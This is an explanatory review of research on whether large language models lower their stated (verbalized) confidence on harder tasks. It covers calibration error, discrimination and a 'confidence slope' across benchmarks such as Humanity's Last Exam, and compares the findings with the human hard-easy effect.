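# Whether language models state lower confidence on harder tasks

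## What it means for stated confidence to follow difficulty

A large language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that writes answers to questions. Some of the answers are wrong, and the wrong ones usually read as smoothly as the right ones. Researchers therefore often ask the model to state, as a number, the probability that its answer is correct, typically from 0 to 100 percent. This number is the model's stated confidence, which many papers call "verbalized confidence." Anyone who can type a question to the model can get this number without access to the model's internal workings.

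A model's accuracy drops when it moves from easy questions to hard ones, and ideally its average stated confidence would drop by the same amount. If a model gets 90 percent of a science quiz right and 50 percent of a logic test right, its stated confidence should average about 90 percent on the quiz and about 50 percent on the test. Researchers disagree about how close real models come to this, partly because they use the word "calibration" for different measurements. The answer matters, for example, to people who want to rank tasks by expected accuracy but don't have the correct answers.

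### How researchers obtain and average the numbers

The simplest prompt asks for an answer and a confidence level together. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) told models to "provide your best guess and the probability that it is correct", on a scale from 0.0 to 1.0. They also tried asking for the probability in a later turn, and asking for several guesses with a probability for each, of which they kept the most probable. In another version, the model chooses a phrase such as "Almost certain" or "Likely", and the researchers convert it into a number. They base the number either on a survey of 123 people or on how often answers with that phrase were right on other questions. With the second method, the number assigned to each phrase comes from the researchers' answer key rather than from the model.

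*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses ten confidence phrases and gives the probability range of each in the prompt ("Likely" means 0.6 to 0.7). The prompt also includes the question and the model's earlier answer, and the model must choose a phrase without any reasoning.

How confidence is measured can limit its average, regardless of how hard the questions are. In *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs*, Yang, Tsai and Yamada (2024) compared 17 prompts on 11 models and 10 datasets. Two of the prompts offered five grades, as letters or as words from "very low" to "very high", which they mapped to 0.1, 0.3 and so on up to 0.9. No model can average more than 0.9 on that scale. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) used the probabilities a model gave to all the options of a multiple-choice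 question. They rescaled these to sum to 1 and took the highest as the model's confidence, which therefore cannot fall below 50 percent with two options or 20 percent with five.

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, departed furthest from the usual way of measuring confidence. They showed the model ten questions, asked how many it could answer correctly, and collected its answers in a separate prompt. Because each estimate covers ten questions, it is useful for studying the average over a dataset but much less so for judging any single answer.

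Researchers can also estimate a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to its words, or from how often it repeats an answer when asked again. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn that the same model can be well calibrated on one signal and badly calibrated on another, so the signals are not interchangeable.

Once every item has a number, the averaging is plain. Let $c_i$ be the stated confidence on item $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For a dataset of $N$ items,

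$$\text{mean stated confidence} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i c_i, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i y_i .$$

Both averages cover only the items left after cleaning. Michael and colleagues started with 230 logic questions from the American law school admission test and kept 86. If cleaning removes hard items more often than easy ones, the remaining dataset is easier than its name suggests.

### Overconfidence and expected calibration error

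Overconfidence is the difference between the two averages:

$$\text{overconfidence} = \text{mean stated confidence} - \text{accuracy}.$$

Overconfidence is mean stated confidence minus accuracy, so a negative value means underconfidence. Michael and colleagues found a mean stated confidence of 88 percent and an accuracy of 79 percent across all their question sets, an overconfidence of 9 points. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports much larger gaps on MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question, where mean stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above accuracy for models that got 16 to 29 percent right.

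Errors in opposite directions cancel in this figure. Suppose a model states 100 on half of the items and 60 on the other half, and gets 80 percent right in each half. Its overconfidence is zero, although every number it gave was off by 20 points. Expected calibration error (ECE) prevents the cancelling. Researchers sort the items into bins of similar confidence, take the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin without its sign, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of items:

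$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m\bigr| .$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of items in bin $m$. In the example ECE is 20 points.

Many papers print accuracy and ECE but leave out mean stated confidence. The missing figure can still be bracketed. Without the absolute value signs, the sum above is exactly mean stated confidence minus accuracy. A sum of absolute values is never smaller than the absolute value of the sum, and so

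$$\bigl|\text{mean stated confidence} - \text{accuracy}\bigr| \le \text{ECE}.$$

Mean stated confidence lies between accuracy minus ECE and accuracy plus ECE. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel, 2019) proves this for classifiers in general. It also shows that versions of ECE that give large gaps more weight, such as the root-mean-square version, are never smaller than ordinary ECE, so the same range holds when they are used instead.

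The argument holds for any number of bins, provided that each bin's confidence is the mean of its items' confidences and not the midpoint of its range. But if a paper averages squared gaps without taking the root, the bound has to use the square root of the reported ECE, so an ECE of 0.04 would allow a gap of 20 points instead of 4. This may apply to Tian and colleagues' ECE, which they describe as an average "(squared)" error.

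Michael and colleagues report all three figures for LifeEval, a test in which models estimate a person's age at death, so their results show how tight the bound is. All values are percentages.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE | Mean stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 53.0 | 26.7 | 79.7 | 79.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.5 | 18.5 | 72.0 | 72.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.4 | 14.2 | 62.6 | 59.9 |
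| GPT-4o | 54.5 | 8.5 | 63.0 | 59.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.0 | 6.3 | 60.3 | 49.8 |

Claude Haiku 3's mean stated confidence is 0.1 above its upper bound, accuracy plus ECE, because of rounding. The bound equals the mean when a model is overconfident in every bin, as Llama 3.1 70B appears to be. It is loose when a model is overconfident in some bins and underconfident in others. For an underconfident model such as Claude Sonnet 4, the lower bound of 47.7 is closer to the mean. Accuracy plus ECE is therefore most informative on hard datasets, where models are often overconfident in every bin.

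### Discrimination

Discrimination is the degree to which right answers carry higher numbers than wrong answers within one dataset. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It has a simple reading: draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random and see which has the higher confidence. In the form given in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026),

$$\text{AUROC} = P(C^{+} > C^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(C^{+} = C^{-}),$$

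where $C^{+}$ is the confidence of the right answer and $C^{-}$ that of the wrong one. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. The half credit for ties matters for stated confidence, because models favour round numbers and repeat them. On LifeEval, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 3 gave nothing but rounded values. A model that states 90 on every item ties every pair and scores 0.5.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out that any rescaling that keeps confidence scores in the same order leaves AUROC unchanged, so a signal can discriminate well and still be miscalibrated. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) describe a model that is right 60 percent of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.6. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated but does not separate right answers from wrong ones. They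 also simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25 percent and an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce its error rate to 5 percent by withholding low-confidence answers, a user would have to discard 52 percent of the correct answers.

### Confidence slope

The confidence slope is the change in mean stated confidence per point of change in accuracy, from one dataset to another. For two datasets,

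$$\text{slope} = \frac{\text{conf}_1 - \text{conf}_2}{\text{acc}_1 - \text{acc}_2},$$

and for more than two it is the slope of the least-squares line through the points, with accuracy on the horizontal axis. A slope of 0 means that the average does not respond to difficulty at all, and a slope of 1 means that it moves point for point with accuracy. At a slope of 0.2, every 10 points of lost accuracy take only 2 points off the confidence and add 8 points of overconfidence.

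When mean stated confidence isn't reported, the ECE bound can still give a minimum slope. With a plain prompt, the Llama-3-70B model tested by Xu and colleagues scored 90.0 percent on high-school biology with an ECE of 2.1, so its mean stated confidence there was at least 87.9 percent. On expert-level chemistry it scored 30.6 percent with an ECE of 50.7, so its mean was at most 81.3 percent. Mean confidence therefore fell by at least 6.6 points while accuracy fell by 59.4, a slope of at least 0.11. If the model was overconfident in every bin on the chemistry questions, the slope is between 0.11 and 0.18.

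### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Overconfidence and ECE measure whether stated confidence matches accuracy, for example whether answers given 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. AUROC measures whether correct answers tend to get higher confidence than incorrect ones within a dataset. The slope measures how much average confidence changes with accuracy from one dataset to another. A good result on one of these measures does not guarantee a good result on another.

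Yang and colleagues made similar distinctions with other measures. Besides calibration, they assess "informativeness", the variety of the numbers a model gives, and "meaningfulness", how much the distribution of those numbers differs between datasets. Neither measure depends on whether confidence rises or falls with difficulty, so a model whose confidence rose on harder datasets would score well on meaningfulness despite its negative slope.

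A model could state 95 on every right answer and 85 on every wrong one. On a dataset where it gets 90 percent right, its mean stated confidence would be 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 85 = 94. On a dataset where it gets 50 percent right, the mean would be 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 85 = 90. Accuracy falls by 40 points between the two and mean confidence by only 4, a slope of 0.10, so someone who saw only the mean confidences would think the datasets were nearly equal in difficulty. Yet the model's confidence discriminates perfectly between right and wrong answers, since a user who accepted the 95s and rejected the 85s would accept every right answer and no wrong ones.

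The arithmetic generalises. Write $a$ for accuracy, $r$ for mean confidence on right answers and $w$ for mean confidence on wrong answers. Then

$$\text{mean stated confidence} = a\,r + (1-a)\,w = w + a\,(r - w).$$

Wenger and colleagues use the same split in their proof. If mean confidence is $r$ on right answers and $w$ on wrong ones in every dataset, then overall mean confidence is a linear function of accuracy with slope $r - w$. A slope of 1 would then require a confidence of 100 on every right answer and 0 on every wrong one. AUROC does not measure this gap, since a gap of 10 points and a gap of 100 points can both yield a perfect score.

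In practice $r$ and $w$ may themselves shift between datasets. For two datasets the exact change is

$$\Delta\text{conf} = \bar g\,\Delta a + \bar a\,\Delta r + (1-\bar a)\,\Delta w,$$

where $\bar g$ is the average gap, $\bar a$ the average accuracy, and $\Delta$ the difference between the datasets. A model with a gap of 10 points can still reach a slope of 0.5 between 90 and 50 percent accuracy, but only if its numbers on right and wrong answers alike come down by about 16 points on the harder dataset. Its confidence must respond to the kind of task as well as to the single answer.

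The opposite extreme is a model that states each dataset's true accuracy as its confidence on every item, 90% for the easy dataset and 50% for the hard one. Its slope is 1 and its ECE is zero, but it has no discrimination within either dataset because it gives right and wrong answers the same confidence. The table compares these invented models with two others.

| What the model states | Mean at 90% accuracy | Mean at 50% accuracy | Slope | AUROC within a dataset | ECE (easy, hard) |
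|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 if right, 85 if wrong | 94 | 90 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 13, 45 |
| The dataset's accuracy on every item | 90 | 50 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0, 0 |
| 90 on every item | 90 | 90 | 0.00 | 0.5 | 0, 40 |
| 100 if right, 0 if wrong | 90 | 50 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0, 0 |

A model that always states 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, by luck, on an easy dataset where it answers 90% of the questions correctly. A test on that dataset alone could not reveal that the model states the same confidence on harder questions.

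Pooling datasets can also hide a model's inability to separate right from wrong answers within each one. If a researcher merges the two datasets in equal numbers and computes a single AUROC for the model that states dataset accuracy, the result is about 0.74, because more of the right answers come from the dataset with the higher stated confidence. Within either dataset, the model still cannot discriminate, so researchers should measure discrimination separately for each.

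### Ways to define difficulty

The confidence slope measures difficulty by the model's own accuracy, which suits the model under test because questions that are hard for people are sometimes easy for a model. However, accuracy is noisy on a small dataset. With 86 questions and a true accuracy near 60 percent, the standard error is about 5 points. Accuracy also includes lucky guesses, which are more frequent when there are fewer options. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) uses chance-corrected accuracy to compare tasks with different numbers of options. The usual correction subtracts the guessing rate from accuracy and divides the result by one minus the guessing rate, so 60 percent correct becomes 0.20 on true/false questions and 0.50 on questions with five options. The slope itself should use uncorrected accuracy, because a stated probability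 of being correct should include the chance of a lucky guess.

Difficulty can also be defined by school level, which does not depend on the model. Xu and colleagues took high-school and college questions in physics, chemistry and biology from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and expert questions in the same subjects from GPQA, written by people who had or were working towards a doctorate. These levels match a human sense of difficulty better than they match a model's performance. With the plain prompt, Claude 3 Sonnet scored 48.7 percent on high-school physics and 52.0 percent on college physics, so it would not be wrong to state equal or higher confidence on the college questions.

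Michael and colleagues built LifeEval so that the experimenter sets the difficulty. The prompt gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess falls within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers use United States life tables to compute the best score any guess could achieve, and define difficulty as 1 minus that score. The type of question stays the same while difficulty varies smoothly. But the source of the difficulty is obvious, since a one-year margin is harder to hit than a twenty-year margin. Adjusting confidence to it doesn't show that a model can recognise a mathematics problem beyond its ability.

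LifeEval reports how fast overconfidence rises with difficulty. Because the models it tested scored fairly close to the ceiling (48 to 55 percent, against an average ceiling of 56.8), this rate is roughly 1 minus the confidence slope, measured across questions instead of datasets.

Researchers can also ask the model to rate the difficulty. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports an experiment with a graduate economics exam in which models recognized the hardest tasks as hard, but their ratings of the other tasks had little relation to whether they succeeded. Such ratings are a poor standard for judging stated confidence, because the same errors in self-assessment could distort both.

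### The three answers

Yang and colleagues found that stated confidence stayed high even as average accuracy fell from 0.9 on their easiest dataset to 0.5 on their hardest.

Stated confidence can also fall too little as tasks get harder, which produces what psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues report this pattern, with overconfidence on hard tests and underconfidence on easy ones.

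Stated confidence tracks difficulty in some models and under some prompts. DeepSeek-R1's LifeEval coefficient of 0.053 implies a slope of about 0.95. GPT-4o's confidence responded more steeply to difficulty, though still not fully, when Xu and colleagues asked for the estimate without the answer.

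## The case that stated confidence hardly moves

Xu and colleagues wrote in 2025 that models asked for their confidence usually state between 80 and 100 percent. Much of the evidence came from *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023), which tested OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's LLaMA 2 and the open model Vicuna. The eight datasets covered arithmetic word problems (GSM8K and SVAMP), commonsense questions (StrategyQA and Sports Understanding), dates, object counting, professional law and business ethics. The plain prompt was "Read the question, provide your answer, and your confidence in this answer", and it defined confidence as how likely the answer is to be true.

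In all five datasets that Xiong and colleagues charted, most stated confidences fell between 80 and 100, nearly always in multiples of 5. Many wrong answers had a stated confidence of exactly 100. The paper doesn't give the mean confidence for each dataset, but that mean can be no higher than accuracy plus expected calibration error (ECE). For GPT-3.5 with the plain prompt, the appendix gives accuracy and ECE on five datasets (all values are percentages).

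| Dataset | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 28 | 66 | 94 |
| Professional law | 45.5 | 44 | 89.5 |
| Date Understanding | 47 | 48 | 95 |
| StrategyQA | 65.8 | 26 | 91.8 |
| Business ethics | 67 | 23 | 90 |

Accuracy more than doubles from the top row to the bottom, while the bound stays within a 6-point range. On GSM8K the bound should be very close to the true mean confidence, because accuracy was well below confidence in every bin. If GPT-3.5 was also overconfident in every bin on the other four datasets, its confidence slope across the five is about −0.08, meaning its stated confidence was flat or very slightly lower on easier datasets.

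Changing the prompt gives a second test on the same questions. When Xiong and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to reason step by step before answering, its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 28 to 80.3 percent and its ECE fell from 66 to 10. As they point out, its stated confidences stayed in the 80 to 100 range, so ECE fell because accuracy rose closer to them. Accuracy plus ECE only went from 94 to 90.3, and AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.55, which means the confidences became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 got 93.6 percent of GSM8K right and stated 100 percent confidence on every question, which gives a low ECE of 6.4 but no separation between right and wrong answers.

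Asking for caution made little difference either. ECE was 27 points when Xiong and colleagues opened the prompt with "You are a confident GPT" and 28 when they opened it with "You are a cautious GPT".

### Science questions from high school to expert level

Xiong and colleagues' datasets differ in subject as well as in difficulty. Xu and colleagues held the subject fixed. They gave Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o nine sets of questions each, at high-school, college and expert level in three sciences. They set the sampling temperature to 0 to minimize variation in the outputs between runs. For the ordinary prompt, which asks for the answer and the confidence together, the table gives accuracy and, after the slash, accuracy plus ECE.

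| Question set | Llama-3-70B | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school physics | 60.0 / 88.4 | 48.7 / 89.6 | 72.0 / 92.6 |
| High-school chemistry | 67.0 / 87.7 | 59.5 / 90.4 | 79.0 / 91.5 |
| High-school biology | 90.0 / 92.1 | 89.7 / 92.0 | 94.8 / 97.7 |
| College physics | 53.0 / 85.8 | 52.0 / 89.0 | 67.0 / 92.3 |
| College chemistry | 56.0 / 85.9 | 54.0 / 89.9 | 59.0 / 90.1 |
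| College biology | 90.0 / 91.4 | 87.1 / 91.3 | 95.7 / 99.7 |
| Expert physics | 35.0 / 82.0 | 28.9 / 84.5 | 43.3 / 86.7 |
| Expert chemistry | 30.6 / 81.3 | 32.2 / 84.0 | 35.0 / 83.5 |
| Expert biology | 54.3 / 84.2 | 47.1 / 87.0 | 68.6 / 88.7 |

Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy varies by 61 points across the nine sets, while its bound varies by 8. GPT-4o's accuracy drops from 79.0 percent on high-school chemistry to 35.0 percent on expert chemistry, but its bound drops only from 91.5 to 83.5.

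Even though the upper bound barely moves, the mean could still drop on the hard sets if it lies far below the bound there. The paper's appendix makes this unlikely. On expert physics with the ordinary prompt, it reports mean stated confidence of 82.1 percent for Llama 3 8B, 83.2 for Llama 3.2 90B, 87.5 for Mixtral 8x7B and 99.0 for Gemma 2 9B. These models got only 32 to 40 percent of the questions right, yet the upper bound, accuracy plus ECE, is within 0.1 point of each mean. If the bound is as close to the mean for GPT-4o on expert chemistry, GPT-4o's slope between the two chemistry sets is at most 8.0 / 44.0, or 0.18.

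The same figures rule out a slope of zero. GPT-4o's mean confidence was at least 91.9 percent (94.8 − 2.9) on high-school biology and at most 83.5 percent on expert chemistry. Its confidence fell by at least 8.4 points while its accuracy fell by 59.8, so the slope is at least 0.14. The same calculation gives at least 0.06 for Claude 3 Sonnet. If both models were overconfident in every bin on expert chemistry, the slopes are at most 0.24 for GPT-4o and 0.14 for Claude 3 Sonnet, close to the 0.11 to 0.18 for Llama-3-70B.

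The paper's results for Llama 3.2 90B are less flat. The model stated 92.4 percent confidence on high-school physics, where it got 65.3 percent right, and 83.2 percent on expert physics, where it got 40.0 percent right. That is a slope of 0.36, about twice GPT-4o's slope for chemistry but still far below 1.

### Two sets of short factual questions

Multiple-choice questions might raise a model's confidence by including the right answer among the options. To test whether their results held for questions without options, Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 random questions each from NQ-open and SimpleQA, two collections of factual questions with short answers. They used the ordinary prompt and a quiz prompt, in which the model answers ten questions and then estimates how many it got right. They report the averages for this test.

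| Prompt | NQ-open: accuracy | NQ-open: mean confidence | SimpleQA: accuracy | SimpleQA: mean confidence | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.0 | 77.2 | 31.0 | 87.0 | −0.23 |
| Quiz | 74.0 | 78.0 | 36.0 | 78.0 | 0.00 |

With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4o's mean confidence was almost 10 points higher on SimpleQA than on the other set, although it did much worse on SimpleQA. With the quiz prompt, both averages were 7.8 out of 10, although accuracy differed by 38 points. The average was lower for SimpleQA only when GPT-4o gave its estimate without answering the questions.

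This is the most striking evidence that stated confidence hardly moves, but it comes from one of the smallest samples. With 100 questions per set, the standard error of each accuracy figure is between 4 and 5 points, so the difference in difficulty is beyond doubt. The difference in confidence is less certain, because the paper doesn't report how widely the individual estimates vary, and each quiz average comes from only ten of them. Two datasets can also differ in ways unrelated to difficulty, such as how familiar the questions look. On the science questions, the same model with the same kind of prompt had a small positive slope. One pair of datasets is not enough to conclude that GPT-4o's confidence generally rises as tasks get harder.

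### Confidence near the bottom of the accuracy scale

These models still answered 29 to 69 percent of expert science questions correctly. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), published in January 2025, is a much harder test, with 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 specialists in over a hundred subjects. Models are prompted for an explanation, an answer and a confidence between 0 and 100 percent, in that order. Phan and colleagues report the root-mean-square version of ECE, so accuracy plus this error is still an upper bound on mean confidence.

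| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Upper bound on mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7 | 89 | 91.7 |
| Grok 2 | 3.0 | 87 | 90.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1 | 84 | 88.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6 | 88 | 92.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 6.6 | 82 | 88.6 |
| o1 | 8.0 | 83 | 91.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text only) | 8.5 | 73 | 81.5 |
| o3-mini (text only) | 13.4 | 80 | 93.4 |

When accuracy is this low, the error also gives a useful lower bound. Let $a$ be accuracy and $R$ the root-mean-square error, both as fractions. No bin's gap can exceed 1, so squaring a gap never makes it larger, and ordinary ECE must be at least $R^2$. Underconfidence can account for very little of that, because in any bin confidence can fall short of accuracy by no more than the accuracy itself. Together these give

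$$R^2 - a \;\le\; \text{mean stated confidence} \;\le\; a + R .$$

GPT-4o's mean stated confidence on the exam was between about 76 and 92 percent, though it answered almost none of the questions correctly. On Xu and colleagues' high-school biology questions, its mean confidence was between 91.9 and 97.7 percent. Its accuracy was 92 points lower on the exam than on the biology questions, while its mean confidence was at most about 21 points lower. The slope is therefore roughly 0 to 0.23 points of confidence per point of accuracy. This comparison is rough because the two experiments used different prompts, but it agrees with the range from the science questions alone.

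Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, showed the same pattern. o1 had an error of 83 and o3-mini had an error of 80. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest error of the eight models, at 73, and its mean confidence was at most 81.5 percent.

Two features of the exam inflate these errors. The minor one is that a second model extracts the confidence from each response and is instructed to record 100 when it finds none. The larger one is how the questions were chosen. Contributors first ran each question through GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 (plus two further versions of o1 if the question was text only). A free-form question passed only if every model failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one model got it right. About 13,000 questions passed, from more than 70,000 attempts.

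Filtering a test to keep only the questions a model got wrong can make even a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose such a model states 80 percent confidence on each of 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. If the examiners keep only those 200, accuracy is zero while mean confidence is still 80 percent, even though that confidence was reasonable for the full 1,000.

The filter can't fully explain the errors, because four of the eight models in the table weren't used for filtering. Those four, Grok 2, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, had errors of 73 to 87, against 83 to 89 for the four used to filter questions. Models tend to fail on some of the same questions, so the filter probably affected all eight to some degree. The exam is good evidence that confidence stayed high on questions these models got wrong, but weaker evidence about how they would respond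 to equally hard questions that weren't chosen because models had failed them.

### Why a lower calibration error can mislead

Calibration errors on the exam have fallen a good deal since then. According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), most models had errors above 70 percent in September 2025. Many of the leading models of 2026 are near 50 or below. This drop may not reflect better self-assessment, because a model whose confidence never changed would show the same improvement as its accuracy rose. If it stated 90 percent on every question, its error would be 87 points at 3 percent accuracy and 45 points at 45 percent.

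*HLE-Verified* (2026) comes close to a controlled demonstration by correcting faulty questions and answers in the exam and testing the same models on the original and revised versions. On the revised subset, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 19.0 to 48.9 percent and its calibration error fell from 74 to 45, so the sum of the two barely moved, from 93.0 to 93.9. Nobody had retrained the model or asked it to be more careful, so much of its apparent overconfidence on those items came from errors in the exam.

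The official leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, reports accuracy and calibration error for newer models. The encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam* lists several of these models as of 1 May 2026, and an earlier copy adds Claude Opus 4.6 as of 18 February. The last column is again the sum of accuracy and calibration error.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Upper bound on mean confidence |
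|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4 | 51 | 97.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3 | 38 | 82.3 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6 | 50 | 90.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2 | 47 | 83.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Thinking) | 34.4 | 46 | 80.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 | 91.4 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's calibration error is 38 points lower than the one Phan and colleagues measured for GPT-4o, but its accuracy is almost 44 points higher, which is enough to explain the whole improvement. GPT-5.4 Pro's error is 13 points lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's, although the two models are about equally accurate, so they must differ in the confidence they state or in how well that confidence matches their right and wrong answers.

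Other entries depart further from the old pattern and don't typically state 80 to 95 percent confidence on these questions. As of November 2026, the second-placed entry on Scale Labs' leaderboard has an accuracy of 46.5 percent and a calibration error of 20, so its mean confidence is at most 66.5 percent. Another entry has an accuracy of 20.3 percent and an error of 34, so its mean confidence is at most 54.3 percent. Without matching figures from an easier dataset, we can't tell how much either model's confidence changes with difficulty. The leaderboard lists an accuracy of 46.1 percent for Claude Sonnet 5.5, one of the newest entries, but no calibration error.

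### High confidence and its exceptions in 2026

In other tests from 2026, models still state high confidence in wrong answers. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audits question-answering systems from six laboratories, including Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The models routinely stated confidence of 90 to 100 percent. In the buried-evidence part of the test, they gave 167 wrong answers, stating confidence above 80 percent for 120 of them and below 50 percent for only 15.

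These counts limit how steep the slope could be. Even if every wrong answer had the lowest confidence its group allows, the mean on wrong answers would be about 67 percent. Right answers can't average more than 100 percent, so the gap between right and wrong answers is at most 33 points. If both averages stayed the same from one dataset to another, the slope would be at most 0.33. The counts pool all six laboratories, and a single model could do better or worse.

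On very hard problems, however, confidence can be well below 80 percent and still be much too high. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) compares one model's stated probabilities of solving open conjectures in geometric analysis with its actual results. The model solved 9 of the 87 problems in the main analysis (10.3 percent), but its mean stated probability was 61.7 percent, and none of its estimates was below 50 percent. The estimates were still somewhat informative about which conjectures it would solve, with an AUROC of 0.71, but they were worse at predicting how many.

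The clearest exception comes from *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tests 15 models and includes questions whose answers the models can't know. On these questions the models tended to state 25 percent confidence, the benchmark's "I don't know" level, and were right far more often than that. So at least some recent models do state low confidence when a question is obviously a guess. These results don't show whether the models also lower their confidence on hard problems that look like ones they could solve.

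## The case that confidence falls, but less than accuracy

Most of the slopes calculated so far are small but positive, so stated confidence falls on harder questions, though by much less than accuracy. Psychologists have seen a milder form of this pattern, the hard-easy effect, in people since the 1970s. Michael and colleagues report the same effect in language models. The meaning of their result depends partly on an old argument about whether the effect in people is real.

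### The hard-easy effect in people

Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff published the standard account in 1977. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips had summarised the experiments in *Calibration of Probabilities* (1976). Each question, such as whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur, had two possible answers. People chose an answer and stated the probability that it was right. The scale ran from 50 to 100 percent, because anyone who puts the chance below 50 percent should choose the other answer.

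Across 16 experiments, the share of correct answers ranged from 43 to 92 percent, but mean stated confidence ranged only from 65 to 86 percent. The two averages had a correlation of 0.91, so people nearly always adjusted their confidence in the right direction, but by too little. The range of confidence was 0.43 times the range of accuracy. Multiplying that ratio by the correlation gives a rough slope of 0.39, so confidence fell by about 0.39 percentage points for each one-point fall in accuracy.

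Two of the tasks were close to impossible. People had to decide whether European or Asian children had drawn a set of sketches, and whether a share price would be higher or lower three weeks after the end of a chart. They got 53 percent right on the sketches and 47 percent on the share prices, and the probabilities they stated were unrelated to whether their answers were correct. In a third task, people had to tell European from American handwriting. Those who first studied ten labelled samples got 71 percent right and were much better calibrated than those who studied unlabelled samples, who got 51 percent right.

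Expertise made no difference to calibration beyond its effect on accuracy. Psychology graduate students got 76 percent right on both psychology and general knowledge questions, and they were equally well calibrated on the two sets.

Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, gave 82 students 18 ten-question trivia quizzes, with an easy, a medium and a hard quiz on each of six topics. After finishing each quiz, and before seeing the answers, students stated a probability for every possible score from 0 to 10. Moore and Healy calculated each student's expected score from these probabilities. They paid students both for high scores and for accurate estimates.

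| Quizzes | Actual score | Estimated score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | 0.01 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | 0.79 |

Between the easy and the hard quizzes, the actual score fell by 8.15 and the estimate by 7.14, a slope of 0.88, which is more than twice the slope in the two-answer experiments. One reason may be that luck matters less in these quizzes. Someone who guesses gets about half of the two-answer questions right. On the hard quizzes, participants got less than one question in ten right, and those who had no answer could count the question as wrong when estimating their score.

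The effect persisted with practice. Participants saw their score after every quiz, but their errors did not steadily decline over the 18 rounds.

### The shrinkage model

One equation describes both the people and the models. Let $p$ be the true chance of success on a task and $c$ the reported confidence. Then

$$c = m + k\,(p - m),$$

where $m$ is a central value and $k$ is the fraction of the distance between $m$ and $p$ that the reported number covers. With $k$ below 1, reports shrink towards $m$. Subtracting $p$ from both sides gives the overconfidence:

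$$c - p = (1-k)\,(m - p).$$

This is positive when $p$ is below $m$, zero when they are equal, and negative when $p$ is above $m$. A person or model that shrinks its reports is therefore overconfident on tasks harder than those where $p = m$ and underconfident on easier ones, and the error grows with the distance between $p$ and $m$.

If $m$ and $k$ are the same for every item, averaging over a dataset gives the same equation, with mean stated confidence in place of $c$ and accuracy in place of $p$. The confidence slope is then $k$. The table shows the stated confidence of three invented models.

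| True chance | $k = 1$ | $k = 0.6$, $m = 65$ | $k = 0.15$, $m = 90$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90 | 80 | 90 |
| 50 | 50 | 56 | 84 |
| 10 | 10 | 32 | 78 |

The last column looks much like the science results for GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B. Researchers who find that confidence hardly moves and those who find a hard-easy effect can therefore be describing the same behaviour with different values of $k$ and $m$. When $m$ is 90, underconfidence appears only on datasets where the model gets more than 90 percent right, so a study without such datasets will find only overconfidence.

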